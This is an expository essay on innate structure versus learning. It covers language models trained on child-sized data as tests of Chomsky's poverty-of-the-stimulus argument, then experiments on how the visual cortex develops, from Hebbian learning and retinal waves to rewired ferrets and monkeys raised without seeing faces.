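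Gold's theorem shows that anyone who learns a language from examples alone must have expectations that exclude some languages in advance. It doesn't specify these expectations, and they need not be about grammar. It also requires the learner to succeed even if an opponent orders the sentences as unhelpfully as possible. If the sentences are instead a random sample, the absence of a sentence is evidence against it. A learner that has heard a million sentences but never "ha ha ha" can conclude that it is probably not allowed. James Horning used this idea in 1969 to show that a learner that prefers simpler grammars can learn a large class of probabilistic grammars from examples alone. Gold's theorem also sets no limit on the number of sentences, so it cannot show whether a child hears enough of them.

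### Two claims about learning from text

Language models bear on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that no learner could acquire grammar from text without built-in rules of grammar. The second is that a learner without such rules could acquire grammar from the amount and kind of language a child hears.

Today's models refute the first claim. A transformer has no built-in rules of grammar, yet large models write grammatical text on any subject. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, for nine constructions that linguists have used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. It preferred the grammatical sentence more than 90% of the time for every construction. Steven Piantadosi drew the broader conclusion in his 2023 paper, *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language*.

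The large models do not test the second claim, because they train on far more words than any child hears. Estimates of the number of words a child hears by age five range from 6 million to 60 million. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, note that current models typically train on trillions. Chomsky's argument is about the evidence children have, so the second claim is the relevant one. Testing it requires much smaller training sets.

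### Does the network need a tree?

Which of the two question rules a small network learns depends partly on its design. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks to turn statements into questions in an artificial English with a 75-word vocabulary. They trained 100 copies of each design from different random starting weights. Every question in the training data fitted both rules, but the rules gave different questions for the test sentences. For "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the structural rule puts "do" first, while the word-order rule puts "don't" first.

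Technical details with no obvious connection to grammar greatly affected how often networks followed the structural rule. Among networks that read a sentence word by word, the typical copy of one design followed it 78% of the time, and the typical copy of another did so 1% of the time. The first design's preference for the structural rule did not carry over to a second task, in which the networks put sentences into the present tense. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should agree with "zebra" and become "swims". All the word-by-word designs nearly always made the verb agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", and wrote "swim".

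McCoy and colleagues then built a network that combines words in the order given by a tree, the branching diagram linguists use to show which words form a unit. The table shows how often the typical copy followed the structural rule:

| Network | Questions | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 1% | 4% |
| Word by word, with brackets marking the units | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped, with the same branching for every sentence | 5% | 7% |
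| Tree-shaped, with the correct tree for each sentence | 99% | 94% |

The network needed both the tree-shaped design and the correct trees. It could still learn the word-order rule when the training sentences clearly supported it, so the design biased what it learned without fully determining it. McCoy and colleagues had set out partly to test the suggestion in *Rethinking Innateness* that innate biases come from the brain's architecture. They found only partial support, because the one design that worked had linguistic structure explicitly built in.

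Children aren't given the correct tree for each sentence, although McCoy and colleagues suggest that they might infer it from intonation or meaning. Their conclusion that architecture must supply the structure also looks too strong now. In later studies, transformers without trees tended to follow the structural rule when they were trained for longer or on next-word prediction. Yang and colleagues point out that these studies mostly used artificial data.

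### Training on what children hear

In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained ten transformers and ten LSTMs, a type of network that reads text one word at a time, to predict the next word in real speech to children. The speech came from the North American part of CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children, with the children's own words removed. This left about 8.5 million words for training, close to the lower estimate of what an American child hears by age three.

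Both types of model predicted ordinary child-directed speech well. The researchers then gave them six possible questions for statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" and checked which question each model rated most probable. The correct answer, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", was the second-rarest choice. The most common was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which moves the first auxiliary to the front and deletes the main one. More than 70% of the choices relied at least partly on word order. Children very rarely make this kind of mistake. Their usual error is to say the main auxiliary twice, as in "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?"

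In a second experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 pairs from the same archive. They almost always got the first word right for new ordinary questions, but when the two rules disagreed, they followed word order more often than structure. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they followed neither rule and usually began the question with the same auxiliary, wherever it stood in the statement. Training them first on next-word prediction, which exposed them to every other construction in the archive, did not reliably help.

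Yedetore and colleagues conclude that a learner probably needs a bias towards hierarchical structure, but they accept that some other general learner might succeed without one. Their networks also lacked intonation, sight, meaning and conversation, though sight cannot be essential, because blind children learn language too. The networks had some help that children don't, because the transcripts were already divided into words.

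Children in the 1987 experiment were between three and six, so some had probably heard several times as many words as these networks read. Yang and colleagues covered this range with training sets of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Transcribed speech made up about three quarters of each set except the largest. In one version, they removed every sentence that directly demonstrated the rule for questions or for reflexives such as "herself". They tested questions, "wanna", reflexives ("The boy said the girl likes herself", not "himself") and islands, which are the parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. For example, one can ask "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"

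The table shows how often each system preferred the grammatical sentence. Guessing would give 50%. The two systems in the 10-million-word columns trained without the direct examples. The last column shows the original GPT-2, which trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

| Construction | Transformer, 10 million words | Five-word statistics, 10 million words | Transformer, 100 million words | Original GPT-2 |
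|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68% | 58% | 82% | 95% |
| Questions | 56% | 61% | 52% | 79% |
| Reflexives | 53% | 45% | 73% | 78% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 77% | 92% | 44% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformer beat chance on all four with only 10 million words and no direct examples, and they take this to show that it extracted structural regularities from indirect evidence. That is plausible for islands. For questions and "wanna" it is doubtful, because a program that predicts each word from the four before it did as well or better. The transformer's score on questions also failed to improve with more data, while children improve a great deal between three and six. On reflexives, children reach about 89% at around six, well above the transformer's score after 100 million words. (GPT-2's poor result on "wanna" probably reflects its training text, since people rarely write the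 word.)

### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have competed to train the best language models on child-sized datasets. The two main tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words. An English-speaking child hears roughly 100 million words by age 12, according to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026). The rules do not limit computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, so the competition measures how well improved methods can make up for less data.

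The usual test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Bazin and colleagues collected these scores:

| System | Training words | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, a 2023 winner | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 100 million | 86% |
| GPT-2 design, predicting the next word only | 100 million | 75% |
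| Individual people | – | about 90% |

The winners of the 2025 round, which learned mostly from the words that were hardest to predict, did not improve on GPT-BERT's scores. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round with a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. By September, the track's highest test score in any of the three languages was 80.75%, in English, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

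GPT-BERT comes close to human performance on this test after training on about as many words as an adolescent has heard, which is impressive, but its training was not much like a child's. Only about 10% of its text was speech to children. A third came from educational web pages, and another third came from Cosmopedia, a collection generated by a large language model that was itself trained on far more text than any child hears. GPT-BERT was also trained partly to fill in missing words using the words on both sides, whereas a listener hears words in order. The first two rounds let designers train their networks on the same text as many times as they liked, and later ones allow ten passes.

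Bazin and colleagues also find no consistent benefit from child-directed speech. GPT-2 networks trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from CHILDES or Wikipedia. The researchers argue that a good model of a child should be sensitive to this difference, and that children and language models therefore probably learn in different ways. This result is weaker evidence than the test scores, because in some societies adults rarely speak directly to small children, and those children still learn to talk.

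### Giving a network a bias through training

A designer can give a network a bias without changing its architecture. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (preprint 2023, journal version 2025), McCoy and Griffiths first trained an LSTM on thousands of tiny artificial languages. A program built each language from a few operations, such as putting two elements in sequence or repeating an element, and produced languages with short definitions more often. In one language, every string is an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B.

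For each language, the training program made a temporary copy of the network, trained the copy on some strings and tested it on others. It then adjusted the original network's weights so that the next copy would learn that language better. This training produced starting weights from which the network learns new languages quickly.

To learn 56 artificial languages it had not seen, the network needed about as many examples as a Bayesian program that searches explicitly for the simplest definition, and about a tenth as many as an ordinary network. The Bayesian program takes up to seven days to learn one language and the network at most two and a half minutes, so McCoy and Griffiths could also train the network on the 8.5 million words from CHILDES that Yedetore and colleagues had used. On that text, the prepared network did only slightly better than the ordinary one, with a perplexity of 19.67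 against 19.75. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would produce the same uncertainty, so lower is better. The difference was larger, 51.2 against 57.4, with a small network and 1/32 of the data.

The prepared network did better on sentences with repeated structures, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", as expected from the repetition in its artificial languages. On one set of grammar tests, its whole advantage came from such sentences. A bias can thus help where it was designed to, but this one did not make the network better at learning English syntax in general.

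In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that McCoy and Griffiths's network has a Bayesian prior. They argue that a prior would balance simplicity against fit throughout learning, whereas the method used only sets the starting point. When they trained the network for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had, it began to memorise its examples and did worse on new strings. They also object to the original scoring, which covered only each language's 25 most frequent strings.

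In one test, every string consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 As, the network had a perfect score on the original measure, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As. The Bayesian program had learned the rule and could continue indefinitely. The criticism of the word "prior" seems right. It is less clear how much the failure at 39 matters for human language, since people lose track of nested clauses after two or three. Generative linguists would answer that this limit comes from people's memory rather than their grammar.

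Yang and colleagues tested three other biases in networks trained on 10 million words. They trained one network first on nested brackets, guided another's attention by the grammatical structure of each sentence, and had a third weight nearby words more heavily early in training, as a child with limited memory might. Guiding attention by grammatical structure helped most on general grammar tests. On the constructions from poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments, the gains were small and varied by construction. McCoy and colleagues' success with trees in a 75-word language therefore does not show that supplying structure is enough for real English.

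### The order of learning

Networks might still learn in a similar order to children. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 GPT-2 networks on Wikipedia articles and gave them 96 language tests after every 100 training steps. The networks learned skills in similar orders, and most skills began to improve at the start of training, though at different speeds.

The researchers compared three of these skills with recordings of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to almost six years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words like "what", and then relative clauses. Of the 48 networks, 46 learned to pass the corresponding tests in the same order.

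The 46 out of 48 match is weaker evidence than it appears. Three skills can come in only six orders, and the networks' results are not independent because they share a design and training text. The simplest sentences are also the most frequent, so almost any learner might start with them. Evanson and colleagues also found that the networks did no better than chance on sentences with relative clauses when the noun nearest the verb differed in number from the subject. The networks had passed the test by matching the verb to the nearest noun, the same shortcut that McCoy and colleagues had seen in their word-by-word networks.

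### Impossible languages

Chomsky has a second objection to language models, which would apply even if they learned from the data a child gets. In 2023 he and two co-authors wrote that they "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". An impossible language breaks principles that all human languages seem to follow, for example by placing a word according to how many words come before it. Chomsky argues that a system that learns such languages as easily as real ones cannot explain why human languages are the way they are.

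Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, found almost no experiments behind this claim and ran their own. They altered the BabyLM text and trained GPT-2 networks on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words of every sentence, either at random or in a fixed way that depended on the sentence's length. In others they reversed all or part of each sentence. For the subtlest change, they replaced the ending of present-tense verbs with a separate marker, S for singular or P for plural. The control version put the marker right after the verb, as in "They clean P his very messy bookshelf", while the impossible version put it four words later, after "bookshelf".

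The networks learned the versions closest to English fastest and best, and random shuffles worst. Networks trained on the control version also assigned a lower probability to a misplaced marker than those that had to count words. Counting was harder for the networks, but they did learn to do it.

Critics have questioned what these comparisons show. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that any learner would find the difficult versions hard because they were more complex or random. This objection is strong against the random shuffles, which destroy the information in word order, but weak against the marker that moves by four words. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking of the impossible languages arbitrary, because nothing explains why one should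 be more impossible than another. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the study never compared a counting rule with one based on phrases. In the control version, the marker directly follows the verb, and a learner can master that rule without recognising any phrases.

Tests in other languages have given mixed results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 usually learned a real language better than altered versions of it, though the difference shrank when the alteration only shuffled nearby words. However, some impossible versions of one language were easier to learn than other real languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) used Wikipedia text in nine languages and six alterations, including one that swaps the first and third words of every sentence. In most cases GPT-2 learned the real and impossible versions equally easily, and sometimes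 it learned the impossible one more easily. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found that models learn impossible languages less well than real ones.

These results conflict less than the titles suggest. The networks have trouble when an alteration separates words that help to predict each other, and little trouble when it leaves most neighbours together, as swapping two words does. A full reversal also keeps each phrase together, but in reverse order. GPT-2 thus seems to have a bias towards local patterns, which only partly matches what makes human languages possible. Chomsky's absolute claim is wrong, but he is right that GPT-2 can learn many languages that no people would develop.

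The ability to learn languages that people cannot does not defend the claim that grammar is unlearnable from text. A learner with this ability has more possible languages to rule out, so if it still learns English, the text must have contained enough evidence.

### What the models show about Chomsky's theory

Piantadosi's critics mostly accept that language models produce grammatical text but deny that this makes them theories of human language. Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, replied to him in 2023 in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*. One of his main points is that a language model estimates how likely a sentence is, whereas speakers also know whether it is grammatical. Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was extremely unlikely before he wrote it, but any English speaker can tell that it is grammatical. Tests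 with matched pairs reduce this problem because the two sentences use nearly the same words, but they don't remove it, because a person can judge a sentence on its own.

Katzir, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla also looked for constructions that models get wrong, including an exception to the rules about islands. A question word normally cannot come from only one of two clauses joined by "and", so "Which book did John buy and Mary read the paper?" is ungrammatical, but it can come from both, as in "Which book did John buy and Mary read?" The models they tested in 2024 did not reliably handle this exception, and the child-scale networks of Yedetore and colleagues were hardly above chance. Failures of large models are weak evidence, as GPT-5.4's scores on other islands show. Failures at child scale matter more, because they can't be fixed by adding text without exceeding a child's input.

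In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, reject both the view that language models make linguistic theory unnecessary and the view that linguists can learn nothing from them. They see the models as working examples of an approach in which grammar is a matter of degree and comes from use, and argue that linguists must re-examine claims about what cannot be learned because of them.

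Bazin and colleagues, who take no side between generative linguistics and its rivals, find that the BabyLM results neither refute the poverty of the stimulus nor show that innate grammar is necessary. A network without linguistic biases that learned syntax as well as a six-year-old, from what a six-year-old has heard, would refute the fourth premise of Chomsky's argument, but a network's failure shows only that its own biases and data were not enough. It could have lacked innate grammar, a better general learning method, or the intonation, meaning and conversation that transcripts leave out.

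## The visual cortex: what plasticity can produce and what is wired beforehand

Chomsky had to infer innate structure from what children hear and say. In the visual cortex, researchers can record from single neurons to see how much structure exists before an animal opens its eyes, and they can control what the animal sees. This makes the visual cortex a good place to test whether general rules of plasticity can produce specialised structure.

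### Hubel and Wiesel's neurons

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from a neuron in a cat's visual cortex while showing the cat light and dark spots. The neuron hardly responded for hours. Then, according to *The life of the cortical column*, it suddenly fired rapidly when they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their projector. The neuron was responding to the faint line that the edge of the slide cast as it moved, not to the dot.

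Each neuron in the primary visual cortex responds to only a small part of the visual field, its receptive field. Most of the neurons Hubel and Wiesel found there responded best to an edge or bar at one orientation. The neurons that send input to the cortex have round receptive fields, in which light at the centre and light in the surrounding ring have opposite effects, so they respond to spots and are not selective for orientation. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a cortical neuron becomes selective by adding up inputs from neurons whose receptive fields have centres along a line.

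These neurons also form orderly maps. Neighbouring neurons have neighbouring receptive fields, an arrangement called retinotopy. Neurons directly above and below each other share a preferred orientation, which shifts gradually along the surface of the cortex. In cats and many monkeys, bands of cortex that respond mainly to the left eye alternate with bands that respond mainly to the right. These bands are called ocular dominance columns.

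### Hebb's rule and its limit

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another. If a neuron receives inputs *xᵢ* through connections of strength *wᵢ*, and its output is *y* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, the simplest version of the rule is

Δ*wᵢ* = *η* *xᵢ* *y*

where *η* is a small learning rate. The rule is local, because each change depends only on the activity of the two neurons that the connection joins. Gradient descent in a deep network, by contrast, needs an error signal from the output.

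Suppose a neuron has two inputs with strengths 0.6 and 0.2, both inputs have the value 1, and *η* is 0.1. The output is 0.8, so each connection gains 0.08. The next output is 0.96, so the next gain is larger. The output grows by 20% each time and exceeds 7,000 after 50 repetitions. Linsker notes in *Perceptual Neural Organization* (1990) that Hebb gave no conditions under which connections could weaken. Every working version of the rule has to add such conditions.

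Erkki Oja's version, from 1982, subtracts a term that grows with the output:

Δ*wᵢ* = *η* *y* (*xᵢ* − *y* *wᵢ*)

In the same example, the first connection now gains 0.1 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.042 and the second 0.1 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.067. The weaker connection catches up, and both settle at about 0.71. The output is then about 1.41. Since 1.41 × 0.71 ≈ 1, the term in brackets is zero and learning stops.

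The rule also finds structure in more varied inputs. Suppose each input is +1 or −1, meaning above or below its average, and the two agree 90% of the time. The strengths again settle at 0.71 each, so the output is ±1.41 when the inputs agree and 0 when they do not. Its variance is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, whereas the output of a neuron that used only one input would have a variance of 1. Oja's neuron computes the combination of its inputs that varies most, which statisticians call the first principal component. Linsker adds that no other neuron with a linear response allows a better estimate of the inputs from the output.

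### Oriented cells from random activity

In *From basic network principles to neural architecture* (1986), Ralph Linsker of IBM reported that a Hebb-like rule, applied to a stack of layers, could produce orientation-selective cells without any input from the environment.

The cells in his first layer were active at random and independently of each other. Each cell in the next layer received connections from a neighbourhood in the layer below, so two cells side by side shared many inputs and tended to be active together. The wiring therefore created correlations that the rule could use in later layers. According to *Receptive Field and Feature Map Formation in the Primary Visual Cortex*, after six layers of connections the cells had round receptive fields with a centre and a surround, and in the seventh they detected oriented bars.

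The last step is surprising because nothing in the rule or the wiring favoured any direction. In a layer of centre-surround cells, close neighbours tend to be active together, while cells slightly further apart tend to be active at opposite times. The rule strengthens inputs that are active together, and more of these can fit into a long band than into a wide disc. The band's direction depends on chance differences in the starting strengths. When Linsker added weak connections between neighbouring cells, the neighbours came to respond to similar orientations, and orientation columns formed.

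None of Linsker's rules was specific to vision, but the result still depended on his choices. The connections had to be local, and oriented cells appeared only for some combinations of neighbourhood size and the amount of correlation needed to strengthen a connection. In Elman's terms, he built in architectural constraints but no representational ones.

### Sparse coding

Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained similar cells in 1996 from photographs. They assumed that the visual cortex describes each image using as few active neurons as possible. Their program cut photographs of natural scenes into small patches and minimised

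*E* = Σₓ (*I*(*x*) − Σᵢ *aᵢφᵢ*(*x*))² + *λ* Σᵢ |*aᵢ*|

*I*(*x*) is the brightness of the patch at pixel *x*. Each *φᵢ* is a small pattern, or feature, and *aᵢ* is the activity of the unit that stands for it. Adding up the features in proportion to the activities gives a reconstruction of the patch, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term is a charge for activity, and *λ* sets how heavy it is. (Olshausen and Field tried several forms of this charge, of which the absolute value is the simplest.)

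Suppose *λ* is 0.1 and a patch contains a single edge. One description uses one unit with activity 1 and leaves an error of 0.05, for a total of 0.1 × 1 + 0.05 = 0.15. Another uses four units with activity 0.5 each and leaves no error, for a total of 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. The program selects the first description because its total is lower, even though it is slightly less accurate.

For each patch, the program first finds the best activities with the features fixed. It then adjusts the features:

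Δ*φᵢ*(*x*) = *η* *aᵢ* (*I*(*x*) − Σⱼ *aⱼφⱼ*(*x*))

With a single unit, this is Oja's rule in different symbols. When there are many units, each learns from the part of the input that the others leave unexplained, so they do not all learn the same feature. The program also has to limit the size of the features, or it could keep making them larger and the activities smaller.

The resulting features were mostly short edges and bars at various positions and orientations, much like the receptive fields Hubel and Wiesel found. Principal components of the same kind of patches are waves that fill the whole patch. They differ because principal components depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels, while the local filters came from higher-order structure, as they did in Ingrosso and Goldt's fully connected networks. Linsker's rule also used only pairwise correlations, but his cells had local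 receptive fields because he had made the connections local.

In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, researchers trained three kinds of network on a million patches of natural images. All three learned oriented filters, but the sparse-coding units were the most selective for orientation, which the researchers attribute to competition between units. Some neurons in monkeys are also more selective than a simple weighted sum of their inputs would allow.

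Linsker's model developed edge detectors from random activity, and Olshausen and Field's developed much the same cells from natural images. Edge detectors in an adult brain are therefore not evidence for either origin, and only experiments on developing animals can tell the two apart.

### Kittens with restricted vision

In the early 1960s Wiesel and Hubel sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut for its first two to three months. When they reopened it, almost no neurons in the visual cortex responded to that eye, although the eye itself was healthy. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long had no such effect. Closing both of a kitten's eyes did less damage than one would expect from lack of use alone, and many neurons still responded to both. The eyes therefore seem to compete for connections. A Hebbian rule with a limit on the total strength of a neuron's connections would produce such competition,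 because one eye's connections could grow stronger only if the other's weakened.

Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper kept kittens in the dark except for about five hours a day, which each kitten spent inside a cylinder painted with either vertical or horizontal stripes. A wide collar hid the kitten's body from view. In 1970 Blakemore and Cooper reported that these cats had no neurons that preferred orientations close to the one they had never seen.

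This became a standard demonstration that experience shapes the brain, but Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk failed to reproduce it in 1975, when they sampled neurons at regular intervals without knowing how each cat had been raised. In 1999 Frank Sengpiel and colleagues imaged the whole surface of the visual cortex in cats raised with stripes. The orientation the cats had seen took up to twice as much area as the unseen one, but neurons for the unseen orientation were still there, so the map did not depend on experience to exist.

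### Structure before vision

Other experiments support that conclusion. Wiesel and Hubel found orientation-selective neurons in newborn macaques. Michael Crair and colleagues found that normal cats and cats whose eyes had remained shut had much the same orientation maps until about three weeks of age. After that, the maps deteriorated in the cats that could not see. Imke Gödecke and Tobias Bonhoeffer raised kittens whose two eyes never saw anything at the same time, and the orientation maps for the two eyes still matched.

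Structure that precedes vision can still depend on neural activity. In a July 1999 review, Miller wrote that activity was widely thought to cause the two eyes' columns to separate. Stryker and William Harris had shown in 1986 that the columns do not separate if a drug silences both retinas during the period when separation normally occurs.

Later that year Justin Crowley and Lawrence Katz challenged this view. They removed the eyes of very young ferrets before the columns form, and found patches of connections in the cortex that looked like normal ocular dominance columns. In 2000 they reported that columns appear in normal ferrets about two weeks before the eyes open. They also found that removing one eye at this stage does not change the columns, even though it leaves the two sides very unequal in activity. They proposed that molecular labels guide the connections, but did not identify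 any.

Removing the eyes does not stop all activity, however. The thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex, still produces its own activity, and Michael Weliky and Katz found in 1999 that this activity was correlated within the layers belonging to each eye. In 2006 Andrew Huberman and colleagues left the eyes in place but used a drug to disrupt the retina's activity during a ferret's first ten days, and the columns did not form normally. If this result and the eye-removal result are both right, a disorderly signal from the eyes does more harm than no signal. That is easier to explain if activity normally helps build the columns than if molecular labels alone build them.

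### Retinal waves

The activity that Huberman disrupted consists of retinal waves. Before the retina can respond to light, its cells fire spontaneously in bursts that spread across it from neighbour to neighbour. Nearby cells therefore fire together, while the two eyes usually fire at different times. A Hebb-like rule could use the shared timing of nearby cells to build a retinotopic map, and the difference in timing between the eyes to separate their inputs. The random activity in Linsker's first layer had played a similar role in his model before researchers knew much about the waves.

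In mice the waves occur during the first two weeks after birth, while the eyes are still closed. According to *Pre-training artificial neural networks with spontaneous retinal activity improves motion prediction* (May, Dauphin and Gjorgjieva, 2024), between about the eighth and eleventh day they travel mostly in one direction, which resembles the flow of the scene past a mouse running forward. When researchers suppressed this directional bias, neurons further along the visual pathway became less selective for the direction of motion.

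Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, showed that an algorithm related to sparse coding finds oriented features in simulated spontaneous activity, as it does in natural images. They call this strategy "innate learning". Behpour, Field and Albert (2021), in *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern*, point out the advantage that an animal can use the same learning algorithm before and after its eyes open.

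Retinal waves make it hard to classify an edge detector as innate or learned. A detector that develops from the waves is innate if "innate" means present before any experience of the outside world, but not if it means acquired without learning, because a learning rule adjusted the detector's connections in response to data. The animal produced those data itself, with a retina whose construction its genes direct. Nativists and empiricists can therefore both cite the case as support while agreeing on all the facts. The waves resemble distilled data in machine learning, since much of what the learner acquires depends on the system that generated its examples.

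### Networks trained on retinal waves

*Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much an artificial network can learn from retinal waves. The researchers used about 60,000 frames of real waves from four mouse retinas, as well as simulated waves. They trained a convolutional network to give similar outputs for consecutive frames and different outputs for frames from different waves. They then fixed its weights and trained only a final layer on photographs. The network was much better than one with random weights at recognising a picture that had shifted position, but only slightly better at sorting pictures into categories. A network pre-trained on the frames in random order was worse at recognising shifted pictures than the one with random weights.

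May and colleagues (2025) studied motion by training networks to predict the next frame of a video from the previous ten. One set of videos simulated a mouse's view as it ran along a corridor, and another came from a camera on a cat's head. Networks that had first learned to predict simulated retinal waves did better at the start and learned faster. This was true even when the waves replaced part of the training on the corridor videos, keeping the total amount of training the same. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pre-trained weights within each layer, so it depended on the individual connections.

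Few details of the waves mattered. Waves without a directional bias worked almost as well, moving squares worked equally well, and blurred waves worked slightly better. The networks seem to benefit from learning that things have edges that move continuously. May and colleagues conclude that waves prime the visual system in a way that direct experience of natural scenes cannot. But the advantage was temporary, and all the networks ended up about equally good. An animal that has to avoid predators as soon as it opens its eyes could still benefit greatly from it.

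Both studies used convolutional networks, which already have local receptive fields that grow from layer to layer, so neither study can show where this structure comes from. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, avoided this problem by using vision transformers with four to six layers. They trained the transformers on up to 160,000 images of waves simulated with settings for chicks. The networks learned to give similar outputs for images within the same 300 milliseconds and different outputs for images further apart in time.

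Pandey and colleagues looked for three features of newborn visual systems. The untrained networks had none of them. After training, the early layers represented lines of similar orientation similarly, the later layers grouped objects by shape rather than colour, and receptive fields grew from layer to layer. All three features became stronger with more training images, and none appeared when the images were in random order.

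The growth of receptive fields is the most interesting result, because an untrained transformer does not have a hierarchy of this kind. The result for shape may have a simpler explanation. Retinal waves carry no information about colour, so training on them would not teach a network to represent it, and the test objects differed only in colour and shape. Pandey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. They supplied the learning rule, the layers and the waves, and in an animal all three depend on genes. The experiment does show that genes would not need to specify edge detectors or the size of receptive fields separately.

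### The rewired ferrets

If the cortex organises itself around its input, an area should develop differently when it receives different input. Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested this in ferrets, which are born at an early stage of development. In newborns, they removed some of the brain regions where nerve fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the auditory thalamus's input from the ears. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex. The first report appeared in 1988, and Linsker cited it in 1990 as evidence that common rules may underlie different senses.

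Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex responded to light, and many were selective for orientation or direction of motion. They also formed a two-dimensional map of the visual field, whereas the auditory cortex normally has a one-dimensional map of sound frequency. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported that the neurons were about as sharply tuned to orientation as those in the normal visual cortex, and that neighbouring neurons tended to respond best to similar orientations.

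The ferrets could use this input. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur rewired one side of each ferret's brain and used the normal side to train the animals to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. When a light then appeared where only the rewired side received the signal, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light, so they treated the signal as something seen even though it reached the auditory cortex.

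The rewired cortex became only partly like a normal visual cortex. Its orientation map was less orderly than a normal one, and its long-range connections were intermediate between those of auditory and visual cortex. The ferrets could tell coarse stripes from a plain surface through the rewired pathway, but not stripes as fine as they could normally see. The input may explain part of the shortfall, since the fibres that grew into the auditory thalamus seem to have come mostly from a class of retinal cells with poor resolution. The differences in connections suggest that the auditory cortex also kept some of its own organisation.

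In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all parts of the cortex perform the same basic operation, based on their similar internal structure. The ferret experiments became the best-known evidence for this idea. The inventor Jeff Hawkins popularised the hypothesis of a single cortical algorithm in *On Intelligence* (2004). The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng later cited the rewiring experiments as a reason to look for one general learning algorithm instead of engineering a separate program for each sense.

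That conclusion is broader than the evidence. Pinker objected in *The Blank Slate* (2002) that hearing and sight may pose similar problems, so that a circuit suited to one could also handle the other, with changes in pitch corresponding to movements in space. The experiment compared two primary sensory areas, and does not show that either could take over language or planning. The rewired input also came from a normal retina, which had already processed it and generated its own waves of activity. The ferrets are strong evidence that genes do not fix in advance what the auditory cortex can represent, but much weaker evidence that one algorithm accounts for the whole cortex.

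### Monkeys raised without faces

Faces are a harder test for general plasticity than edges, because they matter so much to primates and the brain regions that respond to them are in nearly the same places in every individual. In macaques, these regions are a series of small face patches in the inferotemporal cortex, further along the visual pathway than Hubel and Wiesel's neurons. In humans, the best known is the fusiform face area.

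For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaques without letting them see a face. Their caretakers wore welders' masks and played with them several times a day. The monkeys also had toys and furry surrogate mothers, and could hear and smell other monkeys. The researchers later scanned the monkeys' brains while showing them pictures, and compared the scans with those of four normally raised monkeys.

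The control monkeys, which were raised normally, had four or five face patches in consistent places. The monkeys raised without faces had weak, variable or no face-specific responses. Their patches for bodies and scenes were normal, as was the retinotopic map of the whole visual system. Their hand patches were larger, with an average of 311 cubic millimetres of hand-selective cortex against 202 in the control monkeys. In pictures with both faces and hands, the control monkeys looked more at the faces, and the monkeys raised without faces looked more at the hands.

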